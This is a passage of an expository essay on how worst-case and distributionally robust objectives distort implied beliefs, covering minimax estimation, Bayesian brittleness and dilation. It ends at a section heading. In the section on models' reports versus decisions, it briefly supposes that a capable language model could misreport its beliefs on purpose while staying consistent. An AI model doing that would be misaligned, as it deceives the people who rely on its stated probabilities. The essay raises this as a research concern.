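# How worst-case and distributionally robust objectives can distort an AI system's beliefs

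## Beliefs, worst cases and what it means to distort a belief

A worst-case objective scores a choice by how well it does under the least favourable conditions it might meet, rather than on average. Statisticians and economists have studied such objectives since the middle of the twentieth century, and developers of AI systems now use them widely, for example to make an image classifier withstand deliberate tampering or a robot cope with the worst floor it will cross. The objectives often provide that protection, but a system that has learned to do well in the worst case may also come to act, and sometimes to report, as if the worst case were likely.

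Suppose a driver learned almost entirely on icy roads, much as researchers have since trained a simulated car. In July, on dry tarmac, she leaves large gaps and takes bends very slowly, as if ice were common. A passenger watching her drive cannot tell which of three possible explanations is right. She may believe ice is common, since most of the roads she has seen had ice on them. She may know that ice is rare, and say "one day in fifty" if asked, but drive slowly out of a habit she cannot switch off. Or she may think a skid is so terrible that even a remote chance of one justifies driving slowly.

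### Credence, coherence and honest forecasts

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Credences are coherent when they obey the rules of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* shows how incoherent credences can lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and bets accordingly. She pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105 to get $100 back. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

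Conditioning is the standard rule for learning. The agent drops every possibility that the new evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the others by a common factor so that they sum to 1. If the driver's credence in ice is 0.10, and a dashboard warning lights up on 90 percent of icy mornings and 10 percent of dry ones, her credence should rise to 0.50 when the light comes on and fall to about 0.01 when it stays off.

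Coherence also ties today's credence to tomorrow's. The warning comes on with probability 0.18, and 0.18 × 0.50 plus 0.82 × 0.0122 brings the driver back to 0.10, exactly where she started. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, derive the general fact in one line from the law of total probability:

$$\sum_{y} P(\theta \mid y)\,P(y) = P(\theta)$$

Here θ is the hypothesis and y ranges over the possible observations. In their worked example, an analyst compares two hypotheses: that a process succeeds exactly half the time, and that its success rate is unknown. After five successes in a row, the second hypothesis has probability 16/19, or about 0.84. A sixth success, which the analyst expects with probability 0.80, would raise this to 0.90, and a failure would lower it to 0.60. The average of these two values, weighted by how likely each is, is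 still 0.84. An agent can expect to learn something, but it cannot expect the evidence to move its belief in a particular direction on average, because any reason it can foresee for being more confident later is already a reason to be more confident now.

The principle applies only when the agent is certain that she will condition on her evidence and that the evidence will be true, as Briggs (2009) explains in *Distorted Reflection*. For example, someone about to take a drug that makes people 99 percent sure they can fly has no reason to believe now that she can fly. So when an agent's credence moves in a predictable direction, either she expects to update incorrectly or there is something wrong with the rule that produces her credences. The term "non-monotone credence" covers both this kind of drift and what statisticians call dilation, in which a credence becomes less precise whatever the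 agent learns.

Calibration is one measure of how well stated probabilities forecast the world. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if they give a 30 percent chance of rain on a hundred days, it rains on about thirty of them. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. As *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by always stating the event's overall frequency, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a particular day.

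A proper scoring rule is a loss for probability forecasts whose expectation is lowest when the forecaster reports her true credence. The best-known example is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If her credence is 0.7, reporting it gives an expected loss of 0.21, while reporting 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25. The absolute gap is not a proper score, because the same forecaster would expect a loss of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1, which gives her a reason to exaggerate. *Calibration in Context* (2026) splits the expected value of any proper score into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for telling cases apart, and a remainder that reflects how uncertain the outcomes are. Log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, is also proper, and *A comprehensive review of classifier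 probability calibration metrics* (2025) repeats the standard advice to train classifiers on a proper loss.

### The worst-case rule and the belief it implies

The driver may be unable to settle on 0.10 and may say only that the chance of ice is between 0.02 and 0.30. The probability distributions she has not ruled out form her ambiguity set. Philosophers call such a set a credal set when it represents an agent's own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. When evidence arrives, each member conditions on it separately.

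A set of opinions does not by itself pick an action. The worst-case rule, or minimax, does:

$$\min_{a}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P\,[L(a, X)]$$

For each action a, a distributionally robust decision-maker finds the distribution P of the unknown state of the world X, within the ambiguity set 𝒫, that gives the highest expected loss L. It then chooses the action for which this highest expected loss is lowest.

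A numerical example shows how this produces a belief. Suppose that fitting snow chains gives the driver a loss of 1 on a dry road and 0 on ice, while going without gives a loss of 0 on a dry road and 4 on ice. She knows nothing about the weather, so her ambiguity set holds every probability of ice from 0 to 1. If she always fits chains, her worst expected loss is 1. If she instead fits them at random on four mornings in five, her expected loss is 0.8 whether the road is dry or icy. Now suppose an opponent picks the probability of ice, p, knowing that the driver will respond as well as possible. Her expected loss is 1 − p with chains and 4p without. The opponent does the most damage where the two are equal, at p = 1/5, which again gives the driver a loss of 0.8.

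The two calculations give the same number, which is an instance of the minimax theorem that John von Neumann first proved in 1928. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives a version for decisions. It applies when there are finitely many outcomes, the loss is bounded, the ambiguity set is convex (it contains every mixture of its members), the agent may randomise, and a technical condition holds, as it always does when there are finitely many actions. Then a worst-case action exists, and it is also a best response to the least favourable distribution, which is the distribution, in the set or on its boundary, for which the lowest achievable expected loss is highest. For the driver, this is a 1 in 5 chance of ice. She has no opinion about the weather, but her behaviour minimises expected loss for someone who is sure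 of that figure. A system's implied belief is the distribution under which its behaviour would minimise expected loss, whether or not the system represents that distribution anywhere.

An implied belief of this sort need not put all its probability on the most dangerous world, because if ice were certain, the driver would fit her chains and lose nothing. The belief also depends on the losses. If the loss from an unprotected skid rises from 4 to 9, the least favourable probability of ice falls from 1/5 to 1/10, although nobody has learned anything about the weather. Grünwald and Dawid show that under the worst-case rule, a forecaster who knows nothing about a yes-or-no event and is scored with the Brier score should report 1/2. That number follows from the scoring rule and the ambiguity set, and contains no evidence about the event.

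The implied belief can also change from one choice to the next. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference fits only a belief that blue is less likely than red, and the second fits only a belief that blue is more likely. A worst-case rule produces both preferences because it values the bet on blue as if the urn held no blue marbles and the bet on "not blue" as if it held sixty. Anyone who infers a probability from one of these choices and applies it to the other will be wrong about the second. Similar problems arise over time. Grünwald and Dawid, who neither endorse nor reject the worst-case rule, warn that its known conflicts with Bayesian updating remain in their general theory.

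### What a system represents, reports and does

The natural way to define a distorted belief is as one that differs from the credence that conditioning on the same evidence would have given. But "belief" can refer to the system's internal state, the probability it reports when asked, or the probability an observer infers from its actions, and a worst-case objective may distort any one of these without distorting the others.

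What a system represents is the hardest to determine. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for whether an internal state of a language model represents a belief. The state should track the truth (accuracy), fit with the model's other such states (coherence), work the same way across subject matters (uniformity), and affect what the model does (use). They treat coherence and uniformity as matters of degree and hold that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, because too many internal structures would satisfy either one.

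A model's reports of its beliefs are easy to collect but may not be faithful. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that fine-tuning could teach a language model to state systematically distorted probabilities, and they devised a way to check reports against decisions. They gave models a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave the same details and asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, then once an observer knows that probability, the decision should carry no further information about whether the patient is ill. Choices should also shift towards actions that make more sense for a sick patient as the stated probability rises.

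The first condition failed in all sixteen pairings of model and medical task, meaning that the models' decisions contained information about the illness that their reports lacked. The amount of missing information was modest for the stronger models of the 2025 generation. Adding the decision to the report cut the error in predicting the illness by an average of 5 to 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. The second condition held up better, with one clear violation. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that even fully meeting both conditions would prove little about a model's inner beliefs, since a sufficiently capable model could misreport on purpose and still be consistent. Their framework is useful here because it covers agents that guard against the worst of several possible utility functions, so an agent can be cautious in that way and still report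 its beliefs honestly.

Finally, decisions are easy to observe, but by themselves they are poor evidence of belief. In the snow chain example, a driver fits chains whenever the probability of ice times the loss from an unprotected skid exceeds the probability of a dry road times the loss from useless chains. One driver puts the probability of ice at 0.30 and the loss from a skid at 4. Her neighbour puts them at 0.02 and 99. Both fit chains every morning, so watching them for a year would not reveal which one thinks ice is common and which thinks it is rare but catastrophic. Expected loss multiplies each probability by a loss, and the choice depends only on the products. Yamin and colleagues mention the same ambiguity in medical AI, where an agent that skips its follow-up questions may be overconfident about the diagnosis or may be counting the bother to the patient as a loss, and the two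 call for different remedies.

Economists call this the identification problem. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman who privately believes her paralysed husband has a 10 percent chance of recovery. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together, so the odds at which she would bet on his recovery do not reveal the 10 percent. Leonard Savage, whose theory infers beliefs from choices, admitted in a letter that the problem was serious and said he would live with it until something better came along.

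One old reply is that the discrepancy is harmless, because the wrong probability paired with the matching wrong utility still predicts every choice. Tsakas answers that people want beliefs for more than predicting choices. An investor, for example, may want an expert's opinion of house prices to make their own decision. The same applies to worst-case systems. If the driver only drives, it hardly matters whether her caution is in her probabilities or her utilities. But if she also tells the highways department each morning how likely ice is, it matters a great deal, because the department will apply its own utilities to a probability that may already include hers.

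Tsakas avoids this problem by asking about something in which the agent has no stake. An experimenter tells the wife that her husband has an even chance of receiving an experimental drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he received. Her bets on drug against placebo, made separately for the case where he recovers and the case where he does not, therefore reveal her conditional beliefs without distortion. Bayes' rule then recovers her original 10 percent from those beliefs and the known even chance. Most trained systems do not allow such a clean test, but researchers can still hold the facts fixed, change what is at stake, and see whether the apparent probability moves.

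### Two ways to put a worst case inside a training loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a set of examples. If the loss is a proper scoring rule, this pushes the model's predicted probabilities towards the frequencies in those examples. Two families of methods replace part of the average with a maximum, so they change which examples the model must predict accurately.

Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, applies the worst-case rule directly by seeking the decision, or the model parameters, with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place it between two older methods, one that trusts a single distribution and one that ignores probabilities and prepares for the worst outcome. They trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor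 should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early ambiguity sets resembled Scarf's and included some quite implausible distributions, since very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. Many later ones contain every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed data. At a distance of zero, the method reduces to ordinary training. Increasing the distance makes it more pessimistic, because the worst distribution can then differ more from the data.

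Adversarial training takes the worst case one example at a time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The objective still averages over images x and labels y. For each image, an attack searches a set S of changes too small to matter to a human eye for the change δ that most increases the loss of the current model, which has parameters θ. The attack takes repeated small steps in directions that increase the loss, returning to S whenever a step leaves it. Training then adjusts the parameters on the altered image, with the original label, and the cycle repeats. Neither the search nor the training problem has the convex shape that minimax theorems rely on, so nothing guarantees that the finished network is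 the best response to any single distribution. Training still shifts the network's probabilities, because the loss L is usually log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities for the images the network trains on, and the attack has altered those images to make the network fail.

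## Robust Bayes: a prior that depends on the sample size, and posteriors that swing

A Bayesian statistician starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the hypotheses before any data arrive, and conditions on the data to get a posterior. Choosing a prior often involves guesswork. Someone may think an odd-looking coin is probably close to fair, but have no idea what probability to give the hypothesis that it lands heads 70 percent of the time. In robust Bayesian analysis, the statistician replaces the single prior with a class of priors, which serves as the ambiguity set, and checks how much the conclusions vary across it.

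One option is to report the range of estimates that different priors give. A convenient prior for a coin's bias (its probability of heads) is Beta(a, b), which affects the estimate as if the statistician had already seen a heads and b tails. Suppose she considers every Beta(a, a) prior from a = 1, which makes all biases equally probable, to a = 5, which gives more weight to biases near 1/2. After four heads in four tosses, her estimate of the bias ranges from 0.64 to 0.83. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, it ranges only from 0.591 to 0.598, so the choice among these priors makes little difference.

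The other option is to make a single worst-case choice for the whole class. Statisticians call this gamma-minimax, after the letter Γ that stands for the class, and *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) traces it to Herbert Robbins in 1951:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\pi \in \Gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{X \mid \theta}\,[L(\theta, \delta(X))]$$

Here δ is a rule that gives an estimate for every possible data set X, π is a prior, and θ is the unknown quantity. If Γ contains one prior, this is ordinary Bayesian estimation. If Γ contains every prior, it is minimax estimation, which guards against the worst value of θ. Between these extremes, Γ can express partial knowledge. For example, *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) allows bounds on a prior's mean or on the probability of an interval.

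With this formula, the statistician fixes the rule before the data arrive. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) contrasts it with conditional gamma-minimax, in which the statistician first conditions every prior on the data and then minimises the worst expected loss. The two procedures agree when there is a single prior, but generally not when there is a class of priors. Suppose Γ contains every prior for the coin, including those that put all their probability on one bias. A prior entirely on 0.01 or entirely on 0.99 stays the same however the coin lands. The posteriors therefore still cover practically every value between 0 and 1, and the estimate with the smallest worst-case squared error is always 1/2. A statistician who uses the conditional version with this class never learns from the coin, while one who fixes the rule in advance does, although her implied belief has another odd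 property.

### The minimax estimate of a coin's bias

Let X be the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and let the loss be the squared error of the estimate of θ. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, finds the minimax estimate by looking for a Bayes estimate whose expected loss is the same for every θ. Such an estimate must be minimax. If its expected loss is always R, its average loss under its prior is also R. The Bayes estimate minimises this average, so any other estimate has an average loss of at least R under the same prior, and therefore a worst-case expected loss of at least R.

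With a Beta(a, b) prior, the Bayes estimate is (X + a)/(n + a + b). Its expected squared error is its variance plus the square of its systematic error:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{n\theta(1-\theta) + \big(a - (a+b)\theta\big)^2}{(n+a+b)^2}$$

When the numerator is multiplied out, θ² has the coefficient (a + b)² − n, and θ has the coefficient n − 2a(a + b). Both are zero when a = b = √n/2. Substituting these values gives the minimax estimate and its constant expected loss:

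$$\delta(X) = \frac{X + \sqrt{n}/2}{n + \sqrt{n}}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{4(1+\sqrt{n})^2}$$

The minimax estimate is therefore the Bayes estimate for a Beta(√n/2, √n/2) prior, which is a least favourable distribution. This prior gives more weight to biases near 1/2 because the number of heads varies most when the coin is fair, so a fair coin's bias is the hardest to estimate. As in the snow chain example, the prior does not put all its probability on the hardest case.

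The minimax estimate offers modest protection. With 100 tosses of a fair coin, its expected squared error is 0.0021, compared with 0.0025 for the plain proportion X/n. With 100 tosses, it does better than the proportion only if the coin's bias lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. With four tosses, the range is about 0.13 to 0.87. Hoff also points out that the result depends on the loss. If the squared error is divided by θ(1 − θ), which gives more weight to errors about very biased coins, the plain proportion becomes minimax, and it is the Bayes estimate under a uniform prior for every n.

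### Four heads, two answers

Under squared error, the implied prior for a study of four tosses is Beta(1, 1), which makes all biases equally probable and gives a 1 in 10 chance that the bias exceeds 0.9. For a study of 100 tosses it is Beta(5, 5), which lowers that chance to about 1 in 1,100. The priors differ even if both studies use the same coin, because they depend on the number of planned tosses.

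Suppose the first four tosses all land heads. In the four-toss study, the minimax estimate is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 5/6, or about 0.83. The rule for the 100-toss study gives no estimate until the last toss, but conditioning its implied prior on these four heads gives (4 + 5)/(4 + 10) = 9/14, or about 0.64. Each figure is also the probability of heads on a fifth toss. Someone who used both probabilities to set her prices would pay up to $83.33 for a ticket worth $100 if the fifth toss is heads, and would sell the same ticket for $64.29. These two trades form a Dutch book, because she would lose $19.04 however the coin landed.

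This breaks the likelihood principle, which holds that two results carry the same evidence about θ if their probabilities depend on θ in the same way. Four heads have probability θ⁴ in both studies, so the difference between 5/6 and 9/14 comes entirely from the priors. Choosing the prior by the planned number of tosses also breaks the rule that a prior should change only for reasons that bear on the hypothesis. The planned number might be such a reason if the planner knew something about the coin and chose the number accordingly, but the minimax calculation doesn't assume this. Within a single study, the beliefs are coherent, and updating Beta(5, 5) toss by toss gives exactly the minimax estimate after the hundredth toss.

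A defender of minimax can reply that the prior was never anyone's belief. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, says more generally that frequentist inference provides guarantees about procedures and "makes no pretense of representing anyone's beliefs". On this view, the Beta prior is a by-product of the algebra. The minimax estimate guarantees an expected squared error of 1/36 with four tosses and 1/484 with 100, whatever the coin's bias. The guarantee averages over all the results the study could have produced, so it has to depend on the number of tosses.

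This is a good defence of 5/6 as an estimate. It fails if someone treats 5/6 as a credence and uses it to price a bet or as the prior for another study, because the guarantee covers only squared error in the original study. Restricting the class of priors does not always help. If the statistician admits only priors with a mean of 1/2, the gamma-minimax estimate does not change, because Beta(√n/2, √n/2) has that mean for every n and so stays in the class.

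### Small changes to a model, large changes to the posterior

The statistician at the start got a narrow range because she used a small class of priors, each described by a single number, a. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) studied much larger classes and found that the range can be as wide as possible no matter how much data there is.

They begin with a case where small errors in the assumptions produce only a small error in the answer. A bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random and gets ten heads in ten tosses, so the probability that it is the trick coin is about 0.91. If the "fair" coins actually land tails 51 percent of the time, the correct answer is 0.93. Someone who assumed the coins were exactly fair, and also miscounted the bag as 100 coins, would still say 0.91. Errors generally stay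 small like this when there are finitely many possible outcomes.

The problem arises with measurements on a continuous scale. A model here consists of a family of distributions for the data, one for each value of a parameter, and a prior over that parameter. Owhadi and colleagues mainly measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance is 0.001, those probabilities never differ by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Their theorem also covers the Prokhorov metric, a looser measure under which two distributions can still be close if their outcomes are slightly shifted.

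The theorem applies to most standard parametric models and to any tolerance, however small. If the instrument records the data finely enough, some models within that tolerance give posterior estimates at or below the lowest value the original prior allowed, and others give estimates at or above the highest. This holds for any number of data points, whatever their values.

One of their examples shows how this happens. The task is to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, given one observation very close to 0.5. In model A, the parameter θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 puts most of the distribution's probability near 1. The posterior estimate of the mean is 1/2. Model B is the same, except that for every θ below 0.999 it divides the density by a billion inside a tiny window around 0.5. The window is so narrow that the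 total variation distance between the models is negligible, but the observation falls inside it. Values of θ above 0.999 have a prior probability of only 1 in 1,000, and they fit the observation roughly a thousand times worse than the other values do in model A. Together, these two factors reduce their posterior weight by about a million, much less than the billion applied to the other values, so model B's posterior estimate is close to 1. A model that instead leaves the density unchanged only for θ near 0 gives an estimate close to 0.

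*Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?* (Wallstrom and Higdon, 2013) shows how badly the surviving hypotheses can fit the data. In its example, four data points lie between 0.15 and 0.40, and an ordinary analysis estimates θ at 0.26. If small notches at the four points eliminate every θ below 0.99, the estimate rises above 0.99, even though the probability of four points that low is about 10⁻³⁸ when θ is 0.99.

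The same thing happens if closeness means agreement about a finite list of facts. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, consider all priors that share a given distribution for the first k moments of the unknown distribution (its mean, the mean of its square, and so on). However large k is, the range of posterior estimates of the mean widens towards the whole interval from 0 to 1 as the measurements become finer. In the limit, a statistician who applied conditional gamma-minimax to this class would estimate 1/2 whatever the data, just as if she had allowed every prior.

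Owhadi and colleagues give a bound, for a single observation, that relates the range to the measurement error. With one fixed moment, it guarantees that the range reaches at least 0.9 once the error is about one in a million. With ten fixed moments, it guarantees this only when the error is below about one part in 10⁴³, a precision no instrument approaches. The range may widen at larger errors than the bound requires, but they note that at a fixed precision, fixing enough moments seems to remove the effect.

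### Would anyone use such a model?

Wallstrom and Higdon accept the mathematics but deny that it matters in practice. The extreme models have notches exactly where the data fell, so nobody could have specified them in advance or found them plausible afterwards. They think the class of models is too large.

Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in robust Bayesian analysis always depends on the data, so this objection would rule out the whole method. They also tried limiting how much the probability of the data could differ between models. In their example, the quantity of interest is the probability that an outcome exceeds 3/4, and its highest prior value is 0.5. If every model gives the data the same probability, the highest posterior value is also 0.5, but nothing can be learned. The highest posterior value rises to 0.8 if the models may differ from a reference distribution by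 a factor of 2 in either direction, and to 0.99 if they may differ by a factor of 10. If the limit applies to each data point separately, small differences multiply, so a tolerance of 10 percent per point gives a highest posterior value of 0.87 after ten points and 0.99 after 25. They conclude that learning and robustness conflict, because a model can learn only if its hypotheses assign different probabilities to the data.

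The theorems show that the range of answers across every model within a small total variation distance of a given model is uninformative when the data are measured finely enough. The worst case in such a class is a model that makes the data nearly impossible except where the answer is extreme. The theorems do not show that any particular Bayesian analysis is wrong, because a statistician with good reasons for model A has no reason to switch to model B.

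In their online update *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) describe a version of the problem in which the worst prior is not fitted to the observed data. Suppose the prior rules out the true distribution. Moving a tiny fraction of the prior's probability onto the truth barely changes the prior, but with enough data the posterior moves to the truth, which the original posterior can never reach. In the comments, the statistician Christian Hennig objected that nobody needs to consider a prior that rules out a value that might be true. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that avoiding such priors works if the parameter space is bounded and the model contains the truth, but said that a smooth, ordinary prior can still fail if the model is wrong. Their answer is a strong one because most models are at least slightly wrong, although in this example the altered prior is the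 one that gets the right answer.

### Coarser data, stricter closeness and coarsened posteriors

The simplest fix is to record the data less finely. Owhadi and colleagues note that rounding measurements to a fixed grid makes it possible to construct priors that withstand small changes in total variation, but that one can then never learn details finer than the grid. *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) still described whether coarsening works in general as a research question.

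A stricter definition of closeness also removes the extreme models. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, holds the data fixed and compares how probable two models make the data that actually arrived. By this standard models A and B are far apart, since for almost every θ they disagree by a factor of a billion about the one observation that matters. Sprungk proves that with a fixed likelihood, a small change to the prior produces a limited change in the posterior:

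$$d_{TV}(\text{posteriors}) \le \frac{2}{Z}\, d_{TV}(\text{priors})$$

Here d_TV is the total variation distance, and Z, called the evidence, is the average likelihood of the observed data under the original prior, scaled so that no likelihood exceeds 1. If the priors differ by 0.001 and Z is 0.1, the posteriors differ by at most 0.02. If Z is instead 0.0001, the bound is 20, which is uninformative because the distance never exceeds 1. Z typically falls as data accumulate and the posterior concentrates. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (Cvetković and Lie, 2025) also proves lower bounds, which show that sensitivity in general grows as the evidence shrinks. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) extends stability beyond small neighbourhoods, but only by restricting the priors.

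In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015), the analyst assumes that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data, and conditions only on the ideal data being close to the recorded data. This is roughly equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power 1/(1 + n/α), where n is the sample size and α reflects how much corruption she expects. In the paper's coin example, allowing corruption to shift the proportion of heads by about 0.02 gives α = 1,250. The tosses then carry no more weight than 1,250 would in a standard analysis, however many she records.

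Suppose she starts with even odds that the coin is exactly fair, with all biases equally probable otherwise, and records 51 percent heads in 100,000 tosses. Ordinary conditioning leaves a probability of about 1 in 2 million that the coin is fair. Miller and Dunson's formula gives a probability of 0.96, because corruption could easily explain the extra percentage point. With 56 percent heads it gives less than 0.004, so she can still detect a large departure. But her uncertainty never disappears, and if the data are cleaner than she assumed, her posterior is vaguer than it needs to be. *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference* (2023) pursues a similar aim by replacing the usual likelihood with one based on a different measure of fit.

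Newer work has narrowed the dispute. The brittleness and stability theorems both hold because they define closeness differently, but researchers still disagree about which definition suits practice. For example, Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Clay for Robust Decision Bricks*, doubt the value of neighbourhoods based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common stricter measure. Owhadi and colleagues had asked for a general condition that analysts could use to determine in advance whether a Bayesian calculation is stable. Later results supply such conditions only for particular kinds of change and classes of prior.

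## Dilation: when any observation makes a probability less precise

The brittleness theorems need enormous classes of priors, some of them tailored to the data. But a range of probabilities can also widen when the ambiguity set is small and sensible. Sometimes it widens whichever result an observation gives, which is called dilation.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. Let H be the event that it lands heads, and let E be the unrelated claim that it rained in Lima yesterday. All the agent knows about E is that its probability lies between 0.3 and 0.8. A friend who has seen the coin and looked up the weather tells her only whether H and E match, meaning that both are true or both are false.

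Take one distribution from her ambiguity set and let e be the probability it gives to E. The coin is independent of the weather, so H and E are both true with probability e/2 and both false with probability (1 − e)/2. The chance of a match is therefore 1/2, whatever e is. Conditioning gives:

$$P(H \mid \text{match}) = \frac{e/2}{1/2} = e, \qquad P(H \mid \text{no match}) = \frac{(1-e)/2}{1/2} = 1 - e$$

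Before the friend spoke, the probability of heads was exactly 0.5. Afterwards it was between 0.3 and 0.8 if they matched, and between 0.2 and 0.7 if they did not.

If the agent follows the worst-case rule, the widening lowers the prices she will pay. At first she would pay up to $50 for a ticket worth $100 if the coin landed heads. After a match she would pay only $30, and after a mismatch only $20. The price of a ticket on tails also falls, to $20 after a match or $30 after a mismatch. Her implied belief in heads drops whatever she hears, which gives her a reason to stop her friend from speaking. Yet under no single distribution in her set does the probability of heads fall after both reports, since e and 1 − e always average to 0.5. Her price for heads falls in both cases because she sets it as if e were 0.3 after a match and 0.8 after a mismatch.

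### Which sets dilate

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, gave the first systematic account. An observation dilates an event A if, for every result B that it might have,

$$\underline{P}(A \mid B) < \underline{P}(A) \le \overline{P}(A) < \overline{P}(A \mid B)$$

where the lower and upper bars mark the lowest and highest probabilities in the ambiguity set. The new range must extend beyond the old one at both ends.

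They proved that if the set is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex, dilation can occur only if, for each result, the set contains a distribution under which A and that result are independent. In the Lima example, this is the distribution with e = 0.5, under which a match gives no information about the coin. Under distributions with a higher e, a match is evidence for heads, and under those with a lower e, it is evidence for tails. If the agent had known that e was between 0.6 and 0.8, a match would have been evidence for heads under every distribution, and a mismatch evidence for tails. The probability of heads would have moved to between 0.6 and 0.8 after a match, or between 0.2 and 0.4 after a mismatch.

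A set of distributions can include one that makes an event and an observation independent without the event dilating. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, give such a set, in which the event's probability starts between 0.25 and 0.625. One result of the observation changes the range to between 0.06 and 0.92, and the other changes it to between 0.27 and 0.83. The event does not dilate because the second result raises the lower end slightly. The example refuted a condition that Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler had published as exact, and *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance* contains a revised one. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, had already stated an exact condition for observations with only two possible results. In the simple case of mixtures of two distributions, they interpret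 it to mean that dilation occurs when uncertainty about how the event and the observation depend on each other is large compared with uncertainty about the event itself.

Statisticians often build an ambiguity set by contamination. They choose a base distribution P₀ and allow a small share ε of the probability to follow any other distribution:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{(1-\varepsilon)P_0 + \varepsilon Q : Q \text{ any distribution}\}$$

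Let d be P₀(A and B) − P₀(A)P₀(B), which measures how far the base distribution is from making A and B independent. Write Aᶜ for "not A". Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that learning whether B is true dilates A exactly when

$$\varepsilon > \max\left\{\frac{d}{P_0(A)P_0(B^c)},\ \frac{d}{P_0(A^c)P_0(B)},\ \frac{-d}{P_0(A^c)P_0(B^c)},\ \frac{-d}{P_0(A)P_0(B)}\right\}$$

If A and B are independent under the base distribution, d is zero and any contamination causes dilation. For example, suppose A and B each have a base probability of 1/2 and ε is 0.05. The probability of A then starts between 0.475 and 0.525, and learning whether B is true widens this to between 0.452 and 0.548. This is because learning B removes half of the base distribution, but all of the contamination might lie in the half that remains, so its possible share nearly doubles. When B is stronger evidence for or against A,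 dilation needs more contamination. If learning B raised the base probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6, for instance, d would be 0.05 and dilation would need a contamination of more than 20 percent.

When the base distribution is continuous, some pair of events is always exactly independent, so every ε-contamination class around it dilates the probability of some event. Making ε smaller doesn't prevent this, because dilation depends on the shape of the class. Seidenfeld and Wasserman show that among the usual neighbourhoods of the uniform distribution on an interval, only those that limit the ratio between a density's highest and lowest values are immune to dilation. Conditioning scales the density by a common factor, so it cannot increase that ratio.

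Even this immunity disappears once the agent can toss coins. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that if she has an imprecise probability for any event, adding a fair coin and a suitably biased one, both independent of the event, always creates another event whose probability dilates. Suppose E has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the biased coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. The probability that E is true and the biased coin lands heads is then between 0.42 and 0.56. Say that this combined event matches the fair coin if it happens and the fair coin lands heads, or if it doesn't happen and the fair coin lands tails. The probability of a match is exactly 0.5 before the agent sees the fair coin, but afterward it is between 0.42 and 0.56 if the coin landed heads, or between 0.44 and 0.58 if it landed tails. So an agent who can toss such coins can rule out dilation only by giving up imprecise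 probabilities.

The theorem doesn't establish how often dilation affects an event anybody cares about. Wasserman and Seidenfeld knew of a few practical cases, including one in an expert system, but had no measure of how common they were. They also found that ordinary statistical data seem to reduce the problem, since a likelihood function usually favours some hypotheses over others. In 1994 they advised robust Bayesians neither to worry about dilation nor to dismiss it.

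### White, Joyce and the painted coin
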